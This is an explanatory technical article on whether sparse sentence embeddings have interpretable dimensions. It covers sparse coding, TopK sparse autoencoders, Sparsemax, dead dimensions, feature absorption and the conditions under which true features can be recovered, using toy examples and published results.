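# Whether sparsity makes the dimensions of sentence embeddings interpretable, and how the claim is tested

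## What is claimed about sparse sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a sentence or short text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines and many chatbots use these vectors to retrieve text. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and a typical embedding has hundreds or thousands of them. A person who reads the numbers one at a time learns almost nothing about the sentence. Researchers first developed the hypothesis, for single words, that if an embedding is sparse, meaning that only a few of its numbers may differ from zero, each dimension will stand for a property a person can recognise, such as a topic, a turn of phrase or a particular name. How well the evidence supports this hypothesis depends a good deal on how "stand for" is defined.

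### Embeddings and similarity

The network first splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each. A pooling step then combines these into one vector of fixed size, often by averaging them. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) adapted the language network BERT to produce sentence vectors in this way. Finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000 would take about 65 hours with unmodified BERT, which has to process sentences in pairs, but takes about five seconds with Sentence-BERT, which processes each sentence once.

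The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Multiply the vectors position by position, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2 + \dots + x_d y_d}{|x|\,|y|}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0. This single number doesn't explain why two texts are similar. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that a high score may reflect paraphrase, a looser relatedness, relevance to a query, or many shared words. Older "bag-of-words" vectors had one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, so anyone could look up which words two texts shared, but they could not match a paraphrase in different words. Sparse sentence embeddings are an attempt to make the dimensions readable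 again while still matching paraphrases.

The dimensions of an ordinary embedding are unreadable partly because embeddings are compared by cosine. Rotating all the vectors in a collection together changes their numbers but leaves every cosine the same. So a training objective that scores only cosines, like one of Sentence-BERT's three, does nothing to align a meaning with a single dimension.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason, the superposition hypothesis. Texts have far more features than an embedding has dimensions, but any one text has only a few of them. A network can therefore spread each feature over several dimensions and let the features overlap. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations,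 English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Embedding dimensions are not neurons, but a dimension that combines unrelated features is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### A toy example

Suppose that a network gives the caption "a cat lying on a suitcase" the embedding (0.3, 1.0, 0.8). This vector is dense: none of its numbers is zero (in general, nearly all are non-zero). Suppose also that six directions in this three-dimensional space have meanings, which are invented here:

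| Atom | Direction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | snow |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | kitchen |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | traffic |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | cat |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | something lying down |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | water |

Each direction is called an atom, and the whole set is called a dictionary. Half of the "cat" atom plus one "lying down" atom gives exactly (0.3, 1.0, 0.8), so the caption can also be represented by the vector (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.0, 0), which has one dimension per atom. This vector is sparse because most of its numbers are zero. Its fourth and fifth dimensions are active, meaning nonzero. The number of dimensions that may be active for one sentence is k, which is 2 here.

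In the dense vector, the second number adds 0.4 from the cat to 0.6 from the lying down, and a caption about only a kitchen could also have 1.0 there. The sparse vector keeps the two contributions separate. The low k matters because no other pair of the six atoms adds up to this embedding, whereas with k = 3, 0.3 of snow, 1.0 of kitchen and 0.8 of traffic would also give it exactly, which would be nonsense.

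Real systems do the same on a larger scale. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, start from E5, a widely used embedding model with 1,024 dense dimensions, and use a sparse autoencoder to turn each embedding into a vector of 12,288 dimensions with k = 32. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a dense vector into a longer sparse one and rebuilds the original from it. Unlike in the toy example, nobody assigns meanings to the atoms beforehand. An algorithm finds the atoms, and a person or a language model then names each dimension by looking at the sentences on which it is active.

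### A dimension for things lying on things

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, trained a network with k = 15 on human-written photo captions and ranked the captions by their value on one dimension at a time. The ten top-ranked captions on one dimension all have the value 1.00 and describe, among other things, a cat on a suitcase, a man on a beach, some cats on a dock, two cows under a tree, and "a number of items laying on a surface near one another". Trifonov and colleagues conclude that this dimension clearly corresponds to one object lying on another, such as people on couches or items on a surface.

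That reading fits the captions, but all ten contain the word "laying", and seven contain it twice, so the dimension may follow the word and have little to do with the scene. The ten top-ranked captions can't decide between these readings. The value for a caption like "a dog asleep on a rug", which doesn't contain the word, would help.

Trifonov and colleagues could not tell what another dimension of this network captures. Its top ten sentences mention a herd of goats, people in lounge chairs, some large kites and a close-up of bed sheets, among other things. The hypothesis is therefore only that sparse vectors should tend to have more interpretable dimensions than dense ones.

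### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that a dimension "means" lying on something may be committed to rather little or to quite a lot.

The least they can mean is that the top-ranked sentences share a property. People can check this by reading them, or by an intrusion test, in which they try to spot a foreign sentence that an experimenter has slipped in among the top-ranked ones. A program can compute a coherence score, the average similarity between pairs of top-ranked sentences. All of these tests look at the extreme end of one dimension, and that end can be tiny. Shin and Kim's corpus has about 3.8 million sentences, each with 32 of the 12,288 dimensions active, so the average dimension is active on nearly 10,000 sentences. They take the ten highest for naming, a thousandth of the total. (Activity is very uneven. The median frequency they report works out at only about forty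 sentences, and for a dimension like that ten is a decent share.)

The shared property may also be little more than a spelling. In one of Shin and Kim's dimensions, which they label "Rosetta & Rose Entities", a sentence about Rosetta, a piece of translation software, ranks near the top with one about a school called Rosemont. Another dimension is active for sentences about the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the Greek hero, which share the name. Whether this counts as a success for the hypothesis depends on whether a dimension should correspond to a meaning or to any pattern a reader can spot.

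A stronger claim is that a dimension's name predicts which sentences make it active, whether weakly or strongly, including sentences that weren't used to choose the name. A name may fit the top-ranked sentences but not the many unrelated ones on which the dimension is weakly active, or it may fit many sentences on which the dimension is zero. The automated interpretability score tests this claim by having a language model predict, from the name alone, which texts make the dimension active.

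The difficulty of this test depends on the choice of texts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, and as moderately supported if it predicts activity on unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger support requires counterexamples and "hard negatives", texts that nearly fit the description but shouldn't activate the feature. For the dimension above, "a man laying bricks" would be a good hard negative. By this standard, the labels that Shin and Kim's language model wrote from ten top-ranked sentences are weakly supported, though the model could declare a dimension unlabelable if it found no common theme.

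The most demanding claim is that a dimension keeps its meaning on other corpora and that changing it has the expected effect. In photo captions, "laying" nearly always describes a posture. In a newspaper, it can also refer to laying off staff or laying eggs, so a dimension that seemed to detect posture might turn out to track the word. The pattern would then be a dataset artefact, produced by the choice of corpus. Running the same dimension on different text, or comparing it with existing human labels, provides evidence about the first part of the claim.

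To test the other half, one sets the dimension to zero, rebuilds the dense embedding and checks what changes. Shin and Kim did this with a search query about safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators. When they set the dimension they call "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top result dropped to ninth place and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. This shift fits the dimension's name, but it comes from one query, and one would need to set a different active dimension to zero for comparison to know how much of the shift is specific to this one.

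All of these tests need a random control, which is the same test run on random directions, partly random codes or an untrained network. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a good score depends on what the network learned.

### Where the idea comes from

The original argument for sparsity draws on feature-norming studies, in which psychologists ask participants to list the properties of a word or a thing. Participants name only a few properties, and the lists for different things overlap little. In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell applied this idea to word vectors. They argued, in Trifonov and colleagues' summary, that a representation should cover a wide range of features but characterise each item by a small number of key ones.

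Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) illustrate the point with Pittsburgh in their paper on *SPINE*, a later method for sparse word vectors. Someone describing the city might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not that it has no Statue of Liberty. This leads to a second requirement, that the numbers should not be negative. A positive value indicates how strongly a property applies, and a zero means there is nothing to mention.

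This is suggestive support for the hypothesis at best. It gives a reason to think that descriptions which come naturally to people are short, but the hypothesis depends on the converse, that a short code will be a natural description, and this doesn't follow. If one picked fifteen positions at random for every sentence, the resulting vectors would be exactly as sparse as the caption network's but would mean nothing.

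*Decoding The Thought Vector* (Gabriel Goh, 2016) extends the idea from words to whole images and captions. A "thought vector" is what the half of a network that reads the input passes to the half that produces the output. Goh proposed that the vector's individual numbers have no meaning of their own and that the vector is a sum of a few atoms, much as a photograph may carry only a few tags from a very long list. In a captioning network, he found atoms for "holding a cat", for a woman at a counter and for black-and-white pictures.

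Goh's results only partly fit the requirement of non-negative values. The caption atoms mostly had positive weights, which he attributed to the design of that network, but in a network for faces, atoms appeared with both positive and negative weights. He did not settle the main question of whether such networks really represent their data as sparse atoms or whether the atoms are only a convenient approximation.

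Trifonov and colleagues applied sparsity to sentence embeddings in 2018 and reported more coherent dimensions but some loss of embedding quality. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. O'Neill and colleagues then applied the same tool to the embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts.

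In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run a sparse autoencoder on a large language model's internal vectors, token by token, and keep the highest value that each dimension reaches anywhere in the text. This produces a vector with 65,536 dimensions, which they say, with little hedging, "map to interpretable concepts". But before using the vectors to compare different chatbots' answers, they had the 200 most relevant dimensions relabeled to reduce the effect of bad labels.

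## How an embedding is made sparse, and why that might separate meanings

The toy example with the cat on the suitcase started from six ready-made atoms. In practice, a method has to find the atoms and the sparse vectors together, using only a large collection of sentences or dense embeddings. Some methods work on embeddings that a network has already produced. Others build the sparsity into the network itself, so that its later layers receive only a sparse vector.

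### Sparse coding of finished embeddings

Trifonov and colleagues tried both routes. For the route through finished embeddings they trained an ordinary sentence autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a sentence into 500 numbers and a decoder tries to write the same sentence out again from those numbers. They then put the embeddings of all N sentences into a matrix Z, one sentence per row, and looked for two other matrices whose product comes as close to Z as possible:

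$$\min_{E,\,U}\ \lVert EU - Z\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert e_i\rVert_0 \le k, \quad \lVert u_j\rVert_2 = 1$$

The rows of U are the 2,000 atoms, each with 500 numbers. Row e_i of E is the sparse vector of sentence i. It has 2,000 positions, and the condition allows at most k of them to be active (‖·‖₀ counts non-zero numbers). The quantity to minimise is the sum of squared differences between the rebuilt embeddings and the originals.

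The other condition is that every atom has length 1. Without it, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, one could double an atom and halve all the values that multiply it, and the rebuilt vectors would be the same. This rescaling is harmless when the limit is on the number of active dimensions. But an L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values, so longer atoms would reduce the penalty without making the embeddings any sparser.

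Trifonov and colleagues solved the problem with an algorithm called k-SVD, which alternates between two steps. The first keeps the atoms fixed and looks for a good set of k atoms for each sentence. There are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose 15 atoms out of 2,000, too many to try, so programs usually choose greedily. They take the atom with the largest dot product with the embedding, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. For the cat caption, (0.3, 1.0, 0.8), the largest dot product is 1.24, with "lying down". Subtracting its contribution leaves (0.3, 0.256, −0.192), which "cat" fits best. Refitting the two values together gives the right answer, 0.5 for "cat" and 1.0 for "lying down". The second step keeps fixed which sentences use which atoms and improves one atom at a time. It takes the embeddings of the sentences that use the atom, subtracts the contributions of their other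 atoms, and finds the single direction that best fits what remains, using a standard matrix calculation called the singular value decomposition (SVD).

These methods are slow. Makhzani and Frey (2013) object in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* that k-SVD needs a singular value decomposition for every atom in every round, and that even greedy searches take a long time in practice. Each new sentence also needs its own search to find its sparse vector.

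### Sparse layers inside the network

Makhzani and Frey replaced the search with a single step. Their network takes the dot product of the input x with every atom, adds an offset b, keeps the k largest results, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the input from the survivors:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W^{\top}x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Wz + b'$$

The columns of W are the atoms. After each batch, training changes only the weights that belong to surviving dimensions.

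One step is much faster than a search but can go wrong when atoms overlap. In the toy dictionary, the dot products with the cat caption are 1.24 for "lying down", 1.00 for "kitchen" and 0.98 for "cat". Keeping the two largest therefore gives a cat-free kitchen. Makhzani and Frey prove that the single step finds the right atoms if

$$k\,\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2\,z_{\max}}$$

where μ is the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two atoms, and the right-hand side compares the weakest active value with the strongest. In words, few atoms may be active, no two may be very similar, and none of the active ones may be much fainter than the others. The toy dictionary fails badly, with 1.6 on the left and 0.25 on the right. Makhzani and Frey argue that a network whose reconstruction error approaches zero must have learned atoms that overlap little enough. For sentence embeddings this is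 only mildly reassuring, because the error usually stays well above zero.

Makhzani and Frey experimented on images, but two of their observations carry over to sentence embeddings. The first is that when k is small from the beginning, the same few dimensions are used for all the training examples early on. The others are never among the k largest, so they never change. Makhzani and Frey avoided these "dead" dimensions by starting with k = 100 and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. The second is that k affects what the atoms look like. On handwritten digits, k = 100 gave small local marks and k = 40 gave longer strokes, while k = 10 was too sparse. There may be no single set of features to find, and the choice of k partly determines how fine the features are.

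Trifonov and colleagues placed this rule, which they called k-Sparse, between the encoder and decoder of their sentence network and trained everything together. The decoder must reconstruct the sentence from k numbers, so some information is lost. With k = 15, it changed "two cars" to "two buses", and an open box containing four cucumbers to a box that "makes delicious doughnuts". The k-SVD version generally made fewer such mistakes.

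A fixed k treats a three-word caption and a long one alike. Trifonov and colleagues therefore also tried Sparsemax, a function from Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. It replaces a list of scores z by the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - z\rVert^2, \quad p_i \ge 0,\ \ \textstyle\sum_i p_i = 1$$

The solution subtracts one threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero. If z₍ₘ₎ is the m-th highest score, the threshold depends on the largest m for which 1 + m·z₍ₘ₎ exceeds the sum of the top m scores. Then τ is that sum minus 1, divided by m. For the scores (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), m is 2 and τ is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). Softmax would give about (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), and it never gives an exact zero. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 first makes the result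 sparser. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), and 0.2 gives (1, 0, 0).

With Sparsemax, the number of active dimensions can vary from sentence to sentence, but their values must add up to a fixed total. If a caption mentions a second thing, the value for the first usually falls, even though the first is just as present. A Sparsemax value is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how strongly a property applies.

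Prokhorov, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision*, criticise this restriction and take a probabilistic route. They use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution for each sentence and draws the code from it. Training charges for bad reconstructions and also for straying from a prior, a distribution fixed in advance. Their prior for each dimension is a "spike and slab":

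$$p(z_i) = (1-\gamma_i)\,\mathcal{N}(0,1) + \gamma_i\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma \to 0)$$

The dimension's value has probability γᵢ of coming from the spike, a distribution so narrow that the value is practically zero. Otherwise it comes from the slab, an ordinary bell curve. The network learns the γᵢ separately for each sentence. Their prior has two settings, α and β, and choosing α greater than β makes most dimensions likely to be practically zero.

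They tested this on Yelp reviews with five ratings, DBpedia entries from 14 topics and Yahoo questions from 10 topics. An earlier sparse model, which had worked on images, didn't reach a steady level of sparsity on text under any of the settings they tried, whereas the sparsity of their model reliably followed α and β. Adding an L1 penalty to the outputs of an ordinary variational encoder didn't make the codes sparser. A classifier trained on the sparse codes was about as accurate as one trained on dense codes, apart from a small loss on Yelp with 32-dimensional codes that disappeared at 768 dimensions. But overall, they report that higher sparsity tends to go with lower accuracy.

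Prokhorov and colleagues also checked whether texts of one class switch on the same dimensions. They marked each dimension as on or off for each text and averaged the marks within a class. With 32 dimensions, the averages differed clearly between topics on DBpedia and Yahoo but hardly between ratings on Yelp. With 768, the Yelp ratings separated as well. Of the three corpora, DBpedia has the most distinct vocabulary for each class and Yelp the least, so they concluded that the on-off patterns capture class information when it is easy to see from the words. This is decent evidence that the patterns aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that individual dimensions are interpretable. A topic can have a recognisable pattern over 32 dimensions even if no single dimension means anything.

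### Top-k sparse autoencoders and dead dimensions

Most recent work has gone back to finished vectors, but with a trained encoder in place of k-SVD's search. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that O'Neill and colleagues then used on scientific abstracts:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

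This is very close to Makhzani and Frey's network. The main difference is that the encoder has its own matrix and doesn't have to reuse the atoms, so it can learn to correct for some of the overlap between atoms that made the kitchen atom active for the cat caption.

The alternative is to drop the TopK step and add an L1 penalty to the loss. Gao and colleagues give two reasons against it. The penalty lowers every active value a little, including the correct ones, because a smaller value always reduces the penalty. The experimenter also can't set the number of active dimensions directly and has to adjust the penalty's strength to reach it. In their comparisons on language models, TopK also rebuilt the vectors more accurately at the same sparsity.

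Dead dimensions are a serious problem at this scale. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of the dimensions stop activating. They start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, and they add an auxiliary loss, which O'Neill and colleagues write as

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

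Here e is the part of the embedding that the active dimensions did not rebuild, and z_dead is a code that uses only dead dimensions. This loss trains the dead dimensions to rebuild e, until some of them are useful enough to rank among the k largest. O'Neill and colleagues used the 2k strongest dead dimensions and gave the loss a weight of 1/32.

With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million dimensions in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder were dead. O'Neill and colleagues used two to nine times as many dimensions as the original embedding, with k between 16 and 128, and every dimension activated on at least one abstract. However, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, reports that dead dimensions increase at 15 active dimensions in two related designs, even with the auxiliary loss. These dimensions still activate occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive,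 which may mean that training has settled on a poor solution.

Having few dead dimensions helps reconstruction, but it is weak evidence that the dimensions have clear meanings. A revived dimension has learned to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, and the loss does not require that error to consist of recognisable properties.

### When to sparsify, and which vectors

Sparsifying embeddings after a model has produced them has strong practical advantages. It works on any embedding model whose output one can obtain. O'Neill and colleagues used embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small without modifying the model. The dense vectors remain available for search, so search quality does not suffer. Explaining why an existing search engine rates two texts as similar also requires a sparse code for that engine's own vectors, because the readable dimensions of a new network would explain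 only that network's ratings.

Trifonov and colleagues, however, argue that training without a sparsity constraint doesn't push a network to arrange its features so that a later method can separate them, so if each sentence is a combination of a few features, it is better to build that in from the start. They did see clearer patterns in the models with a sparse layer than in the k-SVD codes. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because k-SVD also expanded 500 dimensions to 2,000, while the sparse layers kept the size the same. The experiment also used small recurrent networks trained on film dialogue and photo captions, so it can't show whether sparse training would beat a good autoencoder on top of a modern embedding model.

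The sparse code can be computed either from the pooled sentence vector or from each token vector before pooling. If a sentence has 20 tokens and one of them carries a property with strength 1, averaging over the tokens reduces that strength to 0.05 and mixes the property with everything the other 19 tokens contribute. If each token has 32 active dimensions, the sentence could need up to 640, so faint properties will mostly drop out when the pooled vector is limited to k = 32. Jiang and colleagues instead code each token and take the highest value that each dimension reaches on any token, which keeps the property at full strength.

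But the code made by taking maxima doesn't decode to the pooled embedding. It may describe the text very well without explaining the vector that the search engine compares. Averaging the token codes would preserve the link to the pooled embedding, because decoding is linear apart from a constant offset, so the average code decodes to the average of the rebuilt token vectors. However, the average code is much less sparse. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat a code for pooled embeddings as belonging to a different level of representation, where token positions have disappeared.

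The amount of training data differs as well. A pooled method gets one vector per text, so O'Neill and colleagues had about 272,000 vectors from astrophysics and 153,000 from computer science, while Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens. A property that appears in one text out of 100,000 would be present in two or three of the astrophysics vectors, which is hardly enough to learn an atom from.

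### Why a sparsity cost picks out axes

None of this yet explains why a sparse code should separate meanings. The best argument starts from rotation, which preserves distances as well as cosines. The same freedom exists inside an autoencoder. Let R be any rotation of a dense code z. Then

$$Wz = (WR^{\top})(Rz)$$

so a decoder that first undoes the rotation rebuilds exactly the same vectors from the rotated code. If reconstruction is all that counts, every rotation is equally good.

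A cost on active dimensions removes this freedom. Take a code with two dimensions, one for snow and one for kitchens, and turn it by 45 degrees:

| Caption mentions | Original code | Turned by 45° | Active dimensions | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1.41 |
| a kitchen only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1.41 |
| both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1.41 |

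The lengths and angles are the same in both versions, but a caption about snow alone needs one active dimension on the original axes and two on the turned axes. If only one may be active, the turned code has to drop one of its two values of 0.71, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, half of the vector's squared length. A limit on k therefore makes the reconstruction error depend on the choice of axes, and training can reduce that error. Requiring values to be non-negative also helps, because it rules out the turned code for a kitchen.

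For a caption that mentions both properties, the turned axes need fewer active dimensions than the original ones, as the last row of the table shows. If a share p of the captions mentions both and the rest mention exactly one, the original axes need 1 + p active dimensions on average and the turned axes need 2 − p. The original axes are therefore sparser as long as fewer than half of the captions mention both. (If sparsity is measured by the sum of absolute values, the limit is about 41%.) So the argument that sparsity favours the meaningful axes depends on the properties mostly occurring apart. If snow and kitchens nearly always came together, the sparsest code would have one dimension for the combination and another for the difference between them.

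### When the cheapest code merges two meanings

Many properties of sentences always occur with a more general one. Every sentence about a dog, for example, is also about an animal. Suppose that a corpus has 100 sentences about animals, 20 of them about dogs, and that the dense embedding of a dog sentence is the "animal" direction plus the "dog" direction. A reader would want the "animal" dimension to be active on all 100 sentences and the "dog" dimension on 20, which makes 120 active values. But a single merged dimension, with the direction "animal plus dog", can represent each dog sentence alone. The "animal" dimension is then active only on the other 80 sentences and the merged dimension on the 20 about dogs, which makes 100 active values. Both codes reconstruct every embedding perfectly, but optimizing for sparsity favors the second, even though its "animal" dimension is inactive on sentences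 about dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that sparsity rewards it. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a sentence with both features, the general dimension then has the value 1 − δ and the specific one has the value 1, while the specific atom takes over δ times the general direction. If p₁₁ is the share of sentences with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one, the expected L1 cost is

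$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ increases. For the 100 animal sentences, it drops from 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 = 1.2 per sentence to 1.0. In the proof, the specific atom can grow longer as δ increases. If all atoms must have length 1, the penalty falls only to about 1.08, but full absorption still gives the lowest penalty.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the dimension for the general feature did not activate on exactly the examples that had both. A weaker form of this effect appeared even when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. The general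 dimension's value was then 0.67 on examples with both features, compared with 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone.

The effect also appears outside artificial data. In a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a dimension that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A dimension for the word "short" was active there and also carried the information about the first letter. Removing that dimension made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but not once they had taken out the dimension's "starts with S" component. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, including TopK designs, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. These tests concern the spelling of single words inside language models, so they don't show how often absorption happens in sentence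 embeddings. It could happen there too, because sentence embeddings have the two things the mechanism needs, a hierarchy and a reward for sparsity.

O'Neill and colleagues found groups of related dimensions in their autoencoders, each with a broad "parent" and several narrower "children", so general dimensions can evidently exist alongside specific ones. Ruling out absorption would require checking that the parent is active on every text that activates any of its children.

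Absorption is hard to detect from a dimension's top-ranked sentences. The ten highest sentences on the "animal" dimension would mention horses, cats and cows, and they would look coherent. The list wouldn't show that the dimension is inactive on sentences about dogs. To find that out, one has to start from sentences about dogs and check whether the dimension is zero.

Gao and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which an autoencoder with unlimited dimensions and k = 1 could give practically every vector its own atom. The reconstruction would be perfect and the code as sparse as possible, but the code would be worthless because each dimension would stand for only one text.

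### When the true atoms can be recovered

If somebody has already supplied the dictionary, the question is whether an embedding has only one sparse code in it. A classic result by David Donoho and Michael Elad guarantees this when

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

with μ again the largest overlap between two atoms. (Makhzani and Frey quote the condition without the factor ½, but it is needed.) The toy dictionary has μ = 0.8, so the guarantee covers only k = 1. And indeed, one unit of snow plus one of kitchen gives the vector (1, 1, 0), but so does 0.25 of snow plus 1.25 of cat. The caption about the cat on the suitcase had a unique code with two atoms, but not every caption does.

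Shin and Kim's autoencoder has 12,288 atoms in 1,024 dimensions. In any dictionary of this shape, some pair of atoms must overlap by at least about 0.03, so even in the best case the guarantee of a unique code stops at k = 17, and they use 32. Their codes may still be unique, because the guarantee covers the worst possible embedding, and typical embeddings often have a unique code at much larger k. But uniqueness can't be assumed without testing.

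Usually the dictionary is unknown too, which is much harder. The order of the atoms is always arbitrary, and so is their length unless someone fixes it. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that correlated or hierarchical features can allow substantially different dictionaries with the same low error, and that a method can't reliably recover what is very rare in its training data. In plain words, one can hope to get the true atoms back if:

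- each embedding really is a sum of a few atoms, and k is about right;
- no atom is nearly a combination of a few others;
- every atom occurs often enough, in varied company, and sometimes without its usual companions.

The choice of k can greatly affect how many features a TopK autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which one recovered 98.4% of 128 known features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for real sentences.

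Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. To make each training vector, they switched features on at random, about 20 at a time, gave the active ones slightly varying strengths, and added them up. Then they trained four common types of sparse autoencoder with 3,200 dimensions and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true values. TopK keeps the k largest values for each vector. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some vectors keep more than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each dimension, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

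They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect copy. To measure recovery, they matched each true feature to the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity to it.

| Frequencies of the features | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | TopK | not listed here | 99.9% |
| all equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none |
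| very uneven | TopK | 71% | 43% |
| very uneven | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8, yet it explained two thirds of the variance. This is possible because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely, so 20 atoms chosen freely from almost any such collection will add up to something near the target. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did so much better because its strict limit on each vector leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this separately.

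The uneven case is closer to language. The most common feature occurred in about one vector out of 16 and the rarest in about one out of 300,000, and all four autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the common ones. If the recovered features were the most frequent ones, even the 7 to 9% would account for more than half of all feature activations, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. A typical active dimension in the TopK code could then correspond to a real feature, even though most of the rare features would have no dimension of their own.

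Some conditions are more favourable in the work on sentence embeddings than in this test. The test's dictionary was 32 times as large as the space, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used factors between two and nine and Shin and Kim used 12. Korznikov and colleagues say that small factors make recovery easier. O'Neill and colleagues also used TopK, the type that did best in the test. In one respect the test was easier, because its artificial features were independent of one another. Without related features such as "dog" and "animal", absorption could not occur.

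Rarity is probably the bigger worry. On the same assumption about which features TopK recovered, it recovered none that occur in fewer than about one vector in 1,100. The median dimension in Shin and Kim's autoencoder is active on about one sentence in 95,000. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the cutoff surely depends on the amount of training data, but dimensions for a particular name or an unusual phrase are rare enough to be among the hardest to recover.

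## The precedent in word embeddings with an L1 penalty

Researchers worked on the same hypothesis for single words for several years before the first tests on sentences. Words are easier to study because a vocabulary is a finite list and people can quickly tell whether five words belong together. Most of the word-level methods use an L1 penalty, where later sentence methods use a fixed k, and most were published with a test in which people judged the dimensions.

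### How the penalty produces zeros

Suppose that a dimension would have the value v if only reconstruction mattered, and call the value it actually gets a. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-a)^2 + \lambda\,|a|$$

Start at a = 0, with v positive, and raise a by a tiny amount ε. The first term falls by about vε and the second rises by λε. If v is smaller than λ, the move costs more than it gains, so a stays at exactly zero. If v is larger than λ, a keeps rising until the remaining gap, v − a, is down to λ. Negative values behave in the same way with the signs reversed, which gives the soft-threshold rule:

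$$a = \mathrm{sign}(v)\,\max(|v|-\lambda,\ 0)$$

(Without the ½ in the first term, the threshold is λ/2.) If values may not be negative, every v below the threshold becomes zero.

The table applies this rule to four values, next to a limit of k = 2 and a penalty on the squares, ½λa²:

| Value before | L1 penalty, λ = 0.3 | Limit of k = 2 | Squared penalty, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
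| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |

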